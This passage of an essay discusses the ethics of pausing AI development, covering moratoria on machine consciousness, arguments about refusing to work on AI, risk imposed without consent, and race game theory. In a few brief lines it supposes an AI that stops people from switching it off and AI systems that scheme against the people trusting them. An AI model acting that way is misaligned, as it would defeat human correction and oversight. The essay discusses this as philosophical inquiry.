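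Some results are so bad that a fair vote shouldn't be enough to permit them. Schwitzgebel and Garza try to identify these with their Ethical Precautionary Principle, which says that people creating AI should avoid doing anything heinous by the standards of any reasonable ethical principle that a significant proportion of well-informed theorists accept. This would rule out enslaving rational AIs, which some utilitarians might allow if it made the world happier overall, but which defenders of individual rights would call an atrocity. It would also rule out creating an AI that suffers more than it enjoys life, since utilitarians would object even if some defenders of rights might allow it.

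A rule like this can give too much weight to extreme, false views. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept this and suggest considering only principles supported by at least a substantial minority of experts or of well-informed members of the public. They also think precaution suits AI because nothing too horrible is likely to happen if people don't create an AI that matters as much as a human. If only such an AI could prevent the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, those deaths are the obvious objection.

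The minimum doesn't settle whether to create the trillion people or the ten billion, and it doesn't need to if later generations can still decide. Whether they can depends on engineers, because agreement among philosophers won't make a system's mistakes correctable if the system can stop people from switching it off.

### Whether people could harm the system

The other question is whether AI could suffer. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad. Many people who want to protect AI assume that people can wrong only sentient beings. *Artificial Persons* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the debate about sentience has obscured a more direct route to moral status. If the paper is right, proving that a system feels nothing would not settle whether people can wrong it.

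The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day far outnumber humans, and many of them might suffer. Nobody can calculate that risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to both machines and animals. Metzinger wants researchers to develop both while the ban is in force. Governments could lift the ban before 2050 or extend it, depending on what the researchers learn.

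He has also begun to divide the problem into parts that engineers might be able to test. He lists four conditions a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a model of itself so that it experiences the suffering as its own, have some states that are bad for it, and be unable to recognise its self-model as only a model. If engineers could reliably block any one of the four, they would prevent suffering without explaining consciousness. That is a much more realistic aim for 2050 than solving the whole problem.

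Metzinger admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering could create the first machine that suffers. His ban also includes the word "knowingly", so a company that studied whether its models were conscious might have to stop, while a rival that never looked could carry on. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes the more basic objection that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. If it makes no sense to speak of a machine suffering, the ban protects nobody. But one would have to be very sure of that to ignore the risk, and experts disagree about it.

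Sander Beckers, in *AAAI*, bases his argument for a ban on conscious AI on assumptions that people who fear superintelligence already tend to make. If an AI could be far more intelligent than any human, he sees no reason why it couldn't also suffer far more. Copying makes this worse, because two identical minds in pain suffer twice as much as one, even if together they are no more intelligent.

Beckers considers three excuses for risking AI suffering. The first is that everything people do might lead to terrible suffering. He replies that people can be certain of avoiding AI suffering by not building conscious AI, whereas no policy short of human extinction is certain to prevent extreme human suffering. The second is that an AI might feel immense pleasure instead. He answers that preventing suffering is more important than creating pleasure, and asks the reader to imagine a button that is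 equally likely to break a stranger's leg or heal a broken one. The third, that AI would benefit people enough to justify the risk, is the hardest to dismiss. Being certain of avoiding AI suffering isn't decisive if it means leaving a great deal of human disease uncured.

### Avoiding the doubtful cases

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose a Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, under which people would avoid creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. Creating one forces people to either treat it as a person, and so might lead them to let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, or treat it as a tool, which might be enslaving someone. Companies could still build systems that clearly aren't conscious, and ones that clearly are, if they treat them accordingly. They would wait to build any other kind of system until researchers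 learned whether it was conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that the policy could be quite restrictive, and they allow exceptions.

Developers might not be able to skip systems whose consciousness is in doubt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming that they could move directly from systems that clearly lack consciousness to systems that clearly have it. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) assumes that commercial pressure will produce doubtful systems anyway, and concludes that people should work out how to treat them. That pressure is a good reason to prepare in case avoidance fails, but it doesn't entitle any particular company to build such a system.

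The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that people cannot agree on which cases are uncertain. Some experts confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, while others think the question is open. A company could therefore justify either building or stopping by choosing which expert to follow. Schwitzgebel and Garza could apply their test for moral principles here too, and count a case as doubtful whenever a substantial minority of experts thinks it is. Companies could use this rule, but it might already cover the world's most popular AI products.

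McClelland's solution is for developers to avoid building AI with what he calls valenced states, states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. A system with none can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. Researchers could look for these states without knowing whether the system is conscious. Biologists can similarly know that sharks don't experience colour, because their vision is monochromatic, without knowing whether sharks are conscious.

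Valence may be easier to study than consciousness, and some researchers have already reported "functional emotions" in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether language models make trade-offs to avoid a stipulated pain. But a model trained on human writing may have learned to write like someone in pain without being in pain, and McClelland doesn't say whether current models have valenced states.

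He accepts that his policy would give up a lot if advanced AI turned out to need valenced states, but he thinks it is up to critics to show that it does. How much the policy gives up also depends on the theory of valence. If any state that a program learns to avoid counts as valenced, the ban would cover a great many ordinary programs. McClelland raises this problem against a policy of protecting every system with valenced states, but it also applies to a ban on such systems.

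*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests measures narrower than a moratorium. Governments could ban systems that show the main indicators of consciousness or moral interests, or tax companies for creating or using systems with signs of moral status. The paper argues that well-chosen bans might achieve most of what a moratorium would while allowing many of the benefits of AI.

### What experts thought of a moratorium

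For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents included 18 researchers who study digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median estimate was a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

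Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), with 4 for unsure or indifferent. Of the 65 people who answered, eight thought it would be bad. The median answer was 5, the mean 5.1 and the most common 6.

Supporters of a ban wanted time to improve the science, build institutions and design happier minds, and some thought a wider slowdown would also make AI safer for humans. Opponents feared that computing power would build up during the ban, so digital minds would arrive suddenly and in huge numbers when it ended. They also thought people would lose the chance to learn from a few early digital minds while little was at stake.

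These results show mild approval of an ideal moratorium. Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore whether it could be enforced, but doubts about enforcement are one of the main objections to a real moratorium. They also recruited through networks of people interested in digital minds, and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important. That could have raised support for the moratorium, although people who think digital minds would be wonderful have a reason to oppose it.

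### AI as a moral adviser

Advanced AI might help to answer the ethical questions, so delaying it might also delay the answers. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their minds for good reasons. Such AIs could be wiser, kinder and much faster than people. If there are no moral facts, he suggests, they could find a compromise between the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of people would be totalists, totalism would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament. His essay is about whether to hand over power rather than when, but he is somewhat worried that efforts to prevent a handover in the short term would make it less likely ever to happen.

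People would first have to trust the AI's moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and wants strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, along with a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. He also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans.

None of these checks shows that the AI is right about the ethical questions that matter most. Running a company well is evidence of competence, but many competent executives have bad values. If the AI disagrees with philosophers about an unsettled question, they can't look up the answer. Its developer will also have trained it to find some moral views more reasonable than others, so its agreement with those views is little evidence for them, and the agreement of a million copies would add no more.

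Still, people can learn from an adviser they don't trust. If an AI points out a contradiction in someone's moral view, they can check the reasoning themselves. Finding the contradiction takes skill at philosophy but no power to act in the world, so a pause on more powerful systems needn't delay it. Bentham's Bulldog would probably object, because he expects people to ignore good moral advice when they dislike it. If he is right, AI could improve matters only by making the decisions itself, and people would need far more evidence before letting it do that.

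### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatories at one count, proposes a ban on AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build such AI "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't make lifting the ban depend on moral philosophy.

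Controllability is a technical condition, since it concerns whether people could direct and stop the system. Safety is partly an ethical condition. Scientists might agree that a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but they can't use their scientific expertise to determine whether 1% is low enough, or who may accept that risk for everybody else. Public buy-in is an ethical condition about procedure, since it gives the people who would bear the risk a say whether or not their views are correct.

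Neither condition covers what goals a superintelligence should have or how people should treat it. The ban could end even if the system were suffering, as long as scientists agreed that they could control it and the public liked what it did for them.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it as a demand to wait until the risk is very low, not until someone proves that it is zero. One of his readers asked whether any technology had ever met both of the statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to ban AI more or less for ever. New medicines come close to meeting the safety condition, because in most countries companies can't sell them until regulators accept the evidence from trials. But companies have to make a medicine to test it.

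Dean Ball made a similar objection. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban, but he worried about waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could go on. Researchers could still study weaker systems under the ban, but they might not know whether their findings applied to a superintelligence until someone had built one.

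## Refusing when others will build it anyway

A pause gives researchers time to learn only if the building stops, and one person's refusal rarely stops it. When Tomas resigned, his company replaced him within a week and trained the model on schedule. If this always happens, refusing doesn't change which systems exist or when. (Whether a company's refusal affects its rivals is a separate question of fact.) Refusing then causes no delay, so the case for delay gives no reason to refuse. Critics conclude that a refuser can only be protecting his own record.

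### The no-difference argument

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a common excuse. One of his examples was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that someone else would do it otherwise. An AI engineer could argue in the same way:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same work just as well and just as soon.
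2. The system will therefore be equally dangerous whatever I do.
3. Doing something is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

If she also needs the salary, or would give some of it to charity, the same reasoning implies that she ought to accept.

The argument that others will build it anyway depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if an engineer refused. Being a small part of a large team isn't enough to support it. Glover imagined a hundred bandits robbing a village of a hundred people, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but everyone goes hungry. Each bandit has still stolen a hundred beans, which is one person's lunch. Similarly, if an engineer's work raised the chance of everyone dying by only one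 in a billion, it would cause eight expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Some people are much easier to replace than others. Alexander Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes his campaign to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten people it could not easily replace were ready to leave. He never got to test this. Google signed a deal, and Turner resigned because he felt he could not stay "in good conscience". By then, preventing the deal could not have been a good reason to leave.

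In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, the designer Andy Matuschak (2023) considered whether to build reading tools that used language models. Someone told him that he was just not that important. He thought this was basically right about his direct effect, though he expected imitators and investors to amplify it. But he also wanted to know whether using the models would make him party to something "noxious", which he could be without making it any worse. The main answers to the no-difference argument build on this thought by holding that an act can be wrong even if it doesn't make the outcome worse.

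### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gave the best-known answer in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably pursue it with greater zeal.

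George's case is harder than the one Glover described, since refusing would hurt his family and might speed up the weapons' development. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, would say he should obviously take the job. Williams traced this answer to an idea he called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, even when the harm results from someone else's decision.

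Williams objected that this misdescribes how people relate to their own actions. People build their lives around some of their commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons could be one. Utilitarians have to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should set aside whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would lead to a worse outcome overall. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone. If George gave up his opposition as soon as a keener chemist applied for the job, the other man's plans would determine what George did with his life. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant acting from the commitments that make one's life one's own.

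Williams rejected a simpler argument often credited to him, that George would feel terrible if he took the job and that his misery should count. If taking the job produces the most happiness, George's guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, so a consistent utilitarian should give it little weight or none.

Williams did not claim that integrity always comes first. In his other example, Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot the other one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarians were probably right about Jim and wrong about George. He offered no formula for telling such cases apart, but he asked how much of the objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed, whoever does it.

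If an engineer objects to building advanced AI only because people might die, and they are just as likely to die whether or not she takes part, that objection gives her no reason to refuse. She may even have a reason to stay, if she could catch faults that her replacement would miss. But if she thinks it is wrong in itself to create a mind that might suffer, or to risk strangers' lives, a rival's willingness to do it doesn't make it acceptable for her.

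How much good she could do by staying also matters. Jim would certainly save nineteen people standing in front of him, while George might slightly slow down some research. Tomas was closer to Jim's position, because if he had stayed he would have caught a fault that reached the public. But he could not have known this when he resigned, and Williams accepted that the worse an act is, the more certain its good results have to be.

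Appealing to integrity doesn't settle which commitments deserve respect. A researcher who has devoted her life to building superintelligence could object that stopping would violate her integrity. George has a good case for refusing because of what chemical weapons do to people, and how strongly he feels adds little to that case. Williams also observed that George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, whereas the villagers properly have no interest in Jim's. People whom a badly made AI might kill likewise have no interest in the integrity of a researcher who refuses to work on it.

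### When refusing is self-indulgent

Critics accuse people like George of protecting their own purity at other people's expense. Williams examined this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). He considered only cases where refusing would, beyond reasonable doubt, make the outcome worse. Defenders of refusal sometimes reply that nobody can be sure of the outcome, and Williams called this reply a cop-out when applied to every case.

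Williams defined moral self-indulgence by its motive. A generous woman thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about her own generosity and enjoys the idea of expressing it. He compared a man who acts out of great love for Isolde with one who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan. They may do the same thing, but the second man is concerned with himself instead of Isolde.

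An act isn't self-indulgent just because utilitarians would condemn it. A man who dies courageously doing what he takes to be his duty may be foolish, but he is hardly indulging himself. Utilitarians can also be self-indulgent. Williams described a man who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him, because he likes to think of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. Someone working in AI could be self-indulgent in the same way if she stayed at a company she considers reckless because she admires herself for being less squeamish than those who left.

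A refuser may say that even if others cause the evil, it won't come "through me". Glover named this idea after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who expressed it in his Nobel lecture. The words don't reveal a motive, as Williams pointed out, even though they sound self-regarding. People who say them may be afraid of contamination, too proud to let anyone force their hand, or horrified by what the weapons do.

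Williams also denied that integrity is a motive. People with integrity act from whatever they care about most deeply, and have the courage and self-control to do so. George shows integrity if he turns down the job because he hates chemical weapons, but if he does so to preserve his integrity, he is thinking about himself rather than the weapons.

To see the difference, suppose George could close the laboratory for good, but only if everyone came to believe that he had been its most enthusiastic chemist. He has strong reason to accept if he cares about stopping the weapons, but the bargain is much less attractive if he cares about being seen, or seeing himself, as someone who opposes them.

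Real motives are harder to tell apart. Matuschak noticed that he wanted approval for his inventions and hated the thought of people judging him morally bad. He felt like abandoning AI altogether but didn't want to do it out of fear. He resolved to give up AI work if he came to believe it was morally corroding him. That concern is about himself, but it needn't be self-indulgent, since people with corroded morals hurt others. Williams said it was not at all easy to tell which motive was at work, even in one's own case. He thought that making a heavy sacrifice left less room for self-indulgence but didn't rule it out.

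Even a fair accusation of self-indulgence would not show that George should take the job. In his earlier work Williams made this point about the charge of squeamishness. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong. A critic who tells him to treat it as an unpleasant feeling is assuming that the belief is false, and still has to argue for that. (Whether a bad motive could make a refusal wrong is a further question.)

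Williams ended the later essay with a problem for utilitarians who admire people like George. They want some people to recoil from making poison gas. Such people can't switch off their horror whenever making the gas would have better consequences, so these utilitarians have to accept that it is good for some people to give what utilitarians consider the wrong answer. They could reply that the world needs engineers with more flexible consciences when human survival is at stake, although an engineer who will join any project as long as she can name a worse rival is not very reassuring either.

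### Taking part in a joint wrong

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the 1945 bombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. Kutz held each airman accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally played his part. If he is right, it is a poor excuse that someone else would have done the same work. A man who drives the getaway car takes part in the robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting.

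An engineer who helps to train a dangerous model could be complicit in the same way, if the company is doing something wrong. The bombing of Dresden was meant to destroy, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful products, so the wrong would have to be recklessness, or exposing people to a danger the companies had no right to impose. Complicity therefore can't establish that building AI is wrong, but if it is wrong, complicity can explain why each of a thousand engineers shares in the wrong even though any of them could be replaced.

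That doesn't mean all of them should leave. A doctor who works in a brutal prison is to some extent part of it, but her patients would be worse off without her. An engineer who stays at a reckless company to make it less reckless may have a similar defence, provided she has some success.

*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) criticises AI researchers' role in developing weapons. It uses Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject", which describes someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it. AI researchers benefit through their salaries, funding and status, whether or not they intend their work to be used in a weapon. The paper says that the term isn't meant to assign guilt and that most people are implicated in several such systems. The term is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular researcher should refuse.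 The paper mainly calls for researchers to act together through unions, strikes and coalitions, and so in effect rejects the assumption that refusals change nothing.

### Imposing a risk of death

Many people believe that some acts are off limits even when someone else will do them anyway. Williams gave this view some support by pointing out that Jim's refusal would not make the soldiers shoot. If the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. A company that builds a dangerous system after its rival has stopped is likewise making its own decision.

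Defenders of AI abstention still have to say which moral rule developers would break by building advanced AI. A rule against imposing a risk of death on others without their consent fits better than a rule against murder, since the developers aren't trying to kill anyone.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares developing advanced AI to a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström says that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI's models might endanger.

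Taken literally, the rule would forbid the taxi driver from making the journey, since any drive might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to it. Häggström accepts that some risks, such as one in 10<sup>30</sup>, are too small to matter. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on the difficulty of extending informed consent from medicine to large engineering projects. Hardly any project that affected many people could go ahead if each of them had a veto, but without one, some would bear risks they had not agreed to.

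So the rule needs a limit, and the risk of dying in traffic gives a rough idea of where it might be. About 40,000 of the 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year, or one in 8,500. The table compares this with the risk from an AI system that might kill everyone.

| Chance that the system kills everyone | Expected deaths | Time in which an average American runs the same risk from traffic |
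|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 3 days |
| 1% | 80 million | 85 years |
| 2% | 160 million | 170 years |
| 10% | 800 million | 850 years |

A one-in-a-million risk is no worse for each individual than spending three days around traffic, but across humanity it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls an awful lot of corpses for a single product. He doesn't think this calculation is decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

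The 1% row is more surprising, because Americans face about a 1% risk of dying in traffic over a lifetime, and most of them don't want to ban cars. So the size of the risk can't be the only reason the taxi driver's jump is outrageous. He would risk three passengers' lives to save five minutes, while roads give people a lifetime of access to jobs, food and family. If advanced AI cured most diseases, a 1% risk might be worth taking for many of those exposed to it.

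Even when a risk is worth taking, the people exposed to it may not have consented. A surgeon may not perform an operation with a 1% risk of death on an unwilling patient, however much it would help him. Road traffic also puts people at risk without asking each of them, but nearly everyone who bears that risk also benefits, and voters can demand lower speed limits. People exposed to AI have much less say. A fatal road accident also leaves other people alive to change the rules, which an AI catastrophe might not.

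A reasonable version of the constraint would therefore allow people to be exposed to small risks without their individual consent if they benefit from the practice that creates the risks and can control it through law. Larger risks would need their agreement, at least collectively. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This standard allows a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> risk and rules out a 10% risk, but it doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable.

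The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this number his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative risk would exceed 50% by the thirty-fifth release.

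Even a sound rule against imposing risk may not require an engineer to refuse when a rival will impose the risk anyway. Suppose the taxi passengers are going over the gap whatever happens, and can only choose between a driver with a 1% chance of crashing and one with a 2% chance. They would beg the safer driver to take the wheel, just as the villagers begged Jim. A company that really was safer than its rivals, and whose system would replace theirs, could claim that the public would want it to build. But AI companies have mostly guessed what the public wants, whereas the villagers told Jim. If the two drivers were equally likely to crash, the passengers would have no reason to prefer either, and a driver who didn't want to gamble with their lives could leave the driving to the other.

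### Dirty hands

Some philosophers and writers have thought that keeping one's hands clean can be a failure. In Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands* (1948), a communist party sends Hugo, a young intellectual, to assassinate Hoederer, one of its leaders, who plans an alliance with the party's political enemies. Hoederer mocks Hugo for clinging to his purity, says that his own hands are dirty up to the elbows, and asks whether Hugo thinks anyone can govern innocently. He also accuses Hugo of loving principles rather than people.

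In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer imagined a leader who has to decide whether to order the torture of a rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought a good leader might have to give the order, because a leader who kept his conscience clear and let the bombs go off would fail the people who relied on him. He also thought the torture would still be wrong and the leader should feel guilty about it.

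Amodei's reason for building AI, that authoritarian powers might otherwise control it, resembles the reasoning of Walzer's leader. But the leader acts for citizens who gave him a position of trust, and Williams thought this relationship was one reason to treat dirty hands in politics as a distinct problem. Nobody elected Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to protect them from foreign AI. An ordinary engineer is even less like the leader, although someone in charge of safety testing might reasonably feel that the public depends on her.

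Builders who rely on Walzer's argument also have to concede more than those who give the usual excuse. His leader must admit that ordering torture was wrong, even if someone worse would have ordered it, and be willing to accept the consequences. An executive who thinks that building AI is entirely permissible isn't claiming to have dirty hands.

Above all, dirtying one's hands has to achieve something. Torturing the rebel would be pointless if another prisoner had already revealed where the bombs were. If an engineer's refusal changes nothing, her participation doesn't either, so she can't claim that she has to join for other people's sake. Critics also can't accuse her of putting her clean hands before other people's welfare if her refusal harms nobody. That accusation is serious when she could have prevented harm by staying, as Tomas could.

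### Alignment research with military money

In early 2026 the company AE Studio posted *AICRAFT: DARPA-Funded AI Alignment Researchers* on the forum LessWrong, advertising for alignment researchers to join a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AE Studio would give each of six researchers a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea, and pay each researcher $1,000 for about four hours of work. AE Studio argued that the military can't use systems that pursue hidden goals or behave unpredictably, so it has reason to fund alignment on a scale that charities can't match.

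The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig objected that LessWrong shouldn't welcome such requests. He compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. He wrote that armed forces want AI that is dangerous by design, and that aligning it with their wishes would only help them develop it further.

A commenter answered that the Department of War would build AI whether or not alignment researchers helped, and that its systems would be less well aligned without them. The commenter argued that researchers who refused would bring about the outcome they feared by optimising for "the feeling of clean hands", and thought only one question mattered, which was whether the research would make a catastrophe less likely.

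The remark about clean hands is unfair to Rorvig. He introduced himself as strongly anti-war, but his reasons were about what armies do with AI, and he said nothing about keeping himself pure. By Williams's definition, that isn't self-indulgence. The claim that only the probability of catastrophe matters also assumes the point in dispute, since someone who thinks it is wrong to help make weapons won't accept that standard.

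The commenter's prediction could be true even if every refuser had the best of motives, but it is less certain than it sounds. The commenter considered only that better alignment might prevent a military system from running out of control. It might also make commanders more willing to use the system, and the people it was used against would gain nothing from its obedience.

Another defender of the programme pointed out that DARPA classed the work as fundamental science, like research funded by the civilian National Science Foundation. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give the best reply, although they weren't writing about AICRAFT. They draw on a study by Widder and colleagues of the US Defense Department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Some calls for "basic" research favoured projects that would build long-term relationships between universities and the department or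 train students for the defence workforce. Widder and colleagues concluded that the "basic" label gives scientists moral shelter while drawing them into a military agenda. AE Studio hoped that AICRAFT would lead to much larger government investment in alignment, and mentioned DARPA's goal of "military-grade AI".

The calls for proposals show what the funders wanted, but they are weaker evidence of what the research eventually did. Someone could share these worries and still think a particular experiment would do more good than harm.

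Replaceability also supports the refuser's case. With only six places, a researcher who stayed away would probably leave hers to the next applicant, so little of value might be lost. But AE Studio asked for ideas that nobody else was likely to test, and a researcher with such an idea couldn't count on anyone else to supply it. If the idea might prevent a serious accident, refusing could leave other people worse off, and she would need a reason she could give them.

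## Whether one party's stopping changes what others do

A company that leaves the AI race might persuade others to stop, or it might lose its customers and best engineers to a less careful rival. Which is more likely depends largely on why the others are racing. The no-difference argument leaves out both possibilities because it rests on the assumption that everyone else's plans are fixed.

### Two kinds of race

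Suppose two states are deciding whether to keep building advanced AI. Building it alone would be worth 20 units to either of them, falling behind would cost 60, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000. If at least one of them builds, there is some risk of catastrophe. These are one state's expected results when that risk is 1% and when it is 5%:

| What the two states do | Result at 1% risk | Result at 5% risk |
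|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It continues, its rival stops | +10 | −30 |
| Both continue | −10 | −50 |
| It stops, its rival continues | −70 | −110 |

At a 1% risk, the state does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue, although they would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At a 5% risk, the state no longer wants to continue alone, because it would gain 20 from the lead but lose 50 from the danger. Each state would stop if it were sure that the other would, but would still rather race than be left behind. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

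If the lead is worth 20 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk of catastrophe passes 2%, because the expected loss then exceeds the value of the lead. Two governments could therefore agree about everything except the risk and still want different things from a treaty. A government that put the risk at 1% would be tempted to break it.

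Even in the assurance game, a state needs some trust in its rival before stopping is in its own interest. At a 5% risk, it should stop if the chance that the rival secretly continues is less than one in three. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough that falling behind meant a loss of 15 instead of 60, the state could accept a chance of up to two in three.

Some AI executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he said in the clip that opens Shapira's *Special Report*, though he added that coordination was hard. In March, protesters gathered outside AI companies to demand that each promise to stop if all the others did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, they left out Google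 DeepMind because of what Hassabis had said, and Anthropic had expressed interest but had not explicitly committed.

Such statements can't show which game the companies are in. In both columns of the table, a state that intends to race is better off if its rival stops, so it has a reason to say it would stop too. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990.

Inspections are more useful than promises. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan, which Scott Alexander supports, for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. The deal would then be "trustless", because neither side could defect.

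Fithian and Holliday's proposed ten-year pause relies more on hardware. Holliday told Nautilus that manufacturers could even set up the new chips to run only approved models.

The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty to pause AI wouldn't hold, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when it was ratified, and four more have since acquired the bomb. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The weapons spread much more slowly than that, although the Free Beacon credits American military protection rather than the treaty.

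The comparison is still worrying for anyone who wants a pause on superintelligence. The world has survived four additional nuclear powers, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as the campaigners think, a single country outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe.

### How likely a joint pause has to be

A company that wants to reduce the danger has to compare what happens if it stays with what happens if it leaves. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays in the race. If it leaves and the others race on, the chance rises to 12%, because they are less careful. If its departure leads to a joint pause, the chance falls to 4%.

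Let p be the probability that leaving brings the joint pause. The risk after leaving is then 4p + 12(1 − p), or 12 − 8p, in percentage points. This is below 10 only if p is above 25%. If the company thinks others have a 10% chance of joining it, leaving raises the risk to 11.2%, and at a 50% chance, leaving lowers it to 8%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 12%, which combines two opposite effects. When the careful company leaves, its rivals lose a good example, but they also have one competitor fewer to beat and may hurry less. Losing the example might add four points to the risk and the slower race might take away two, which gives 12%. If the company's presence speeds up the race more than that, leaving looks better:

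| Risk removed by the slower race | Risk if the company leaves and nobody follows | Chance of a joint pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14% | more than 40% |
| 2 points | 12% | more than 25% |
| 3 points | 11% | more than 14% |
| 4 points | 10% | any chance at all |
| 5 points | 9% | none |

In the last row the company should leave even if it is sure that nobody will follow.

The idea that an extra competitor adds danger has some theoretical support. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. Disaster became more likely as teams were added and as each team grew more hostile to the others' success. But the modelled teams all have the same motives, so the model is a poor guide to what happens when the most careful one leaves.

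The calculation above also assumes that a joint pause can happen only if the company leaves. If the company could stay and use its position to persuade governments to impose one, the risk from staying would be below 10%. With a 20% chance of a joint pause after staying, that risk would be 8.8%, and the company should leave only if leaving would raise the chance of a joint pause above 40%.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and recent events are hard to interpret. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If so, its rivals used the time to catch up. But Anthropic was delaying a release, and its rivals may not have seen that as an invitation to stop training.

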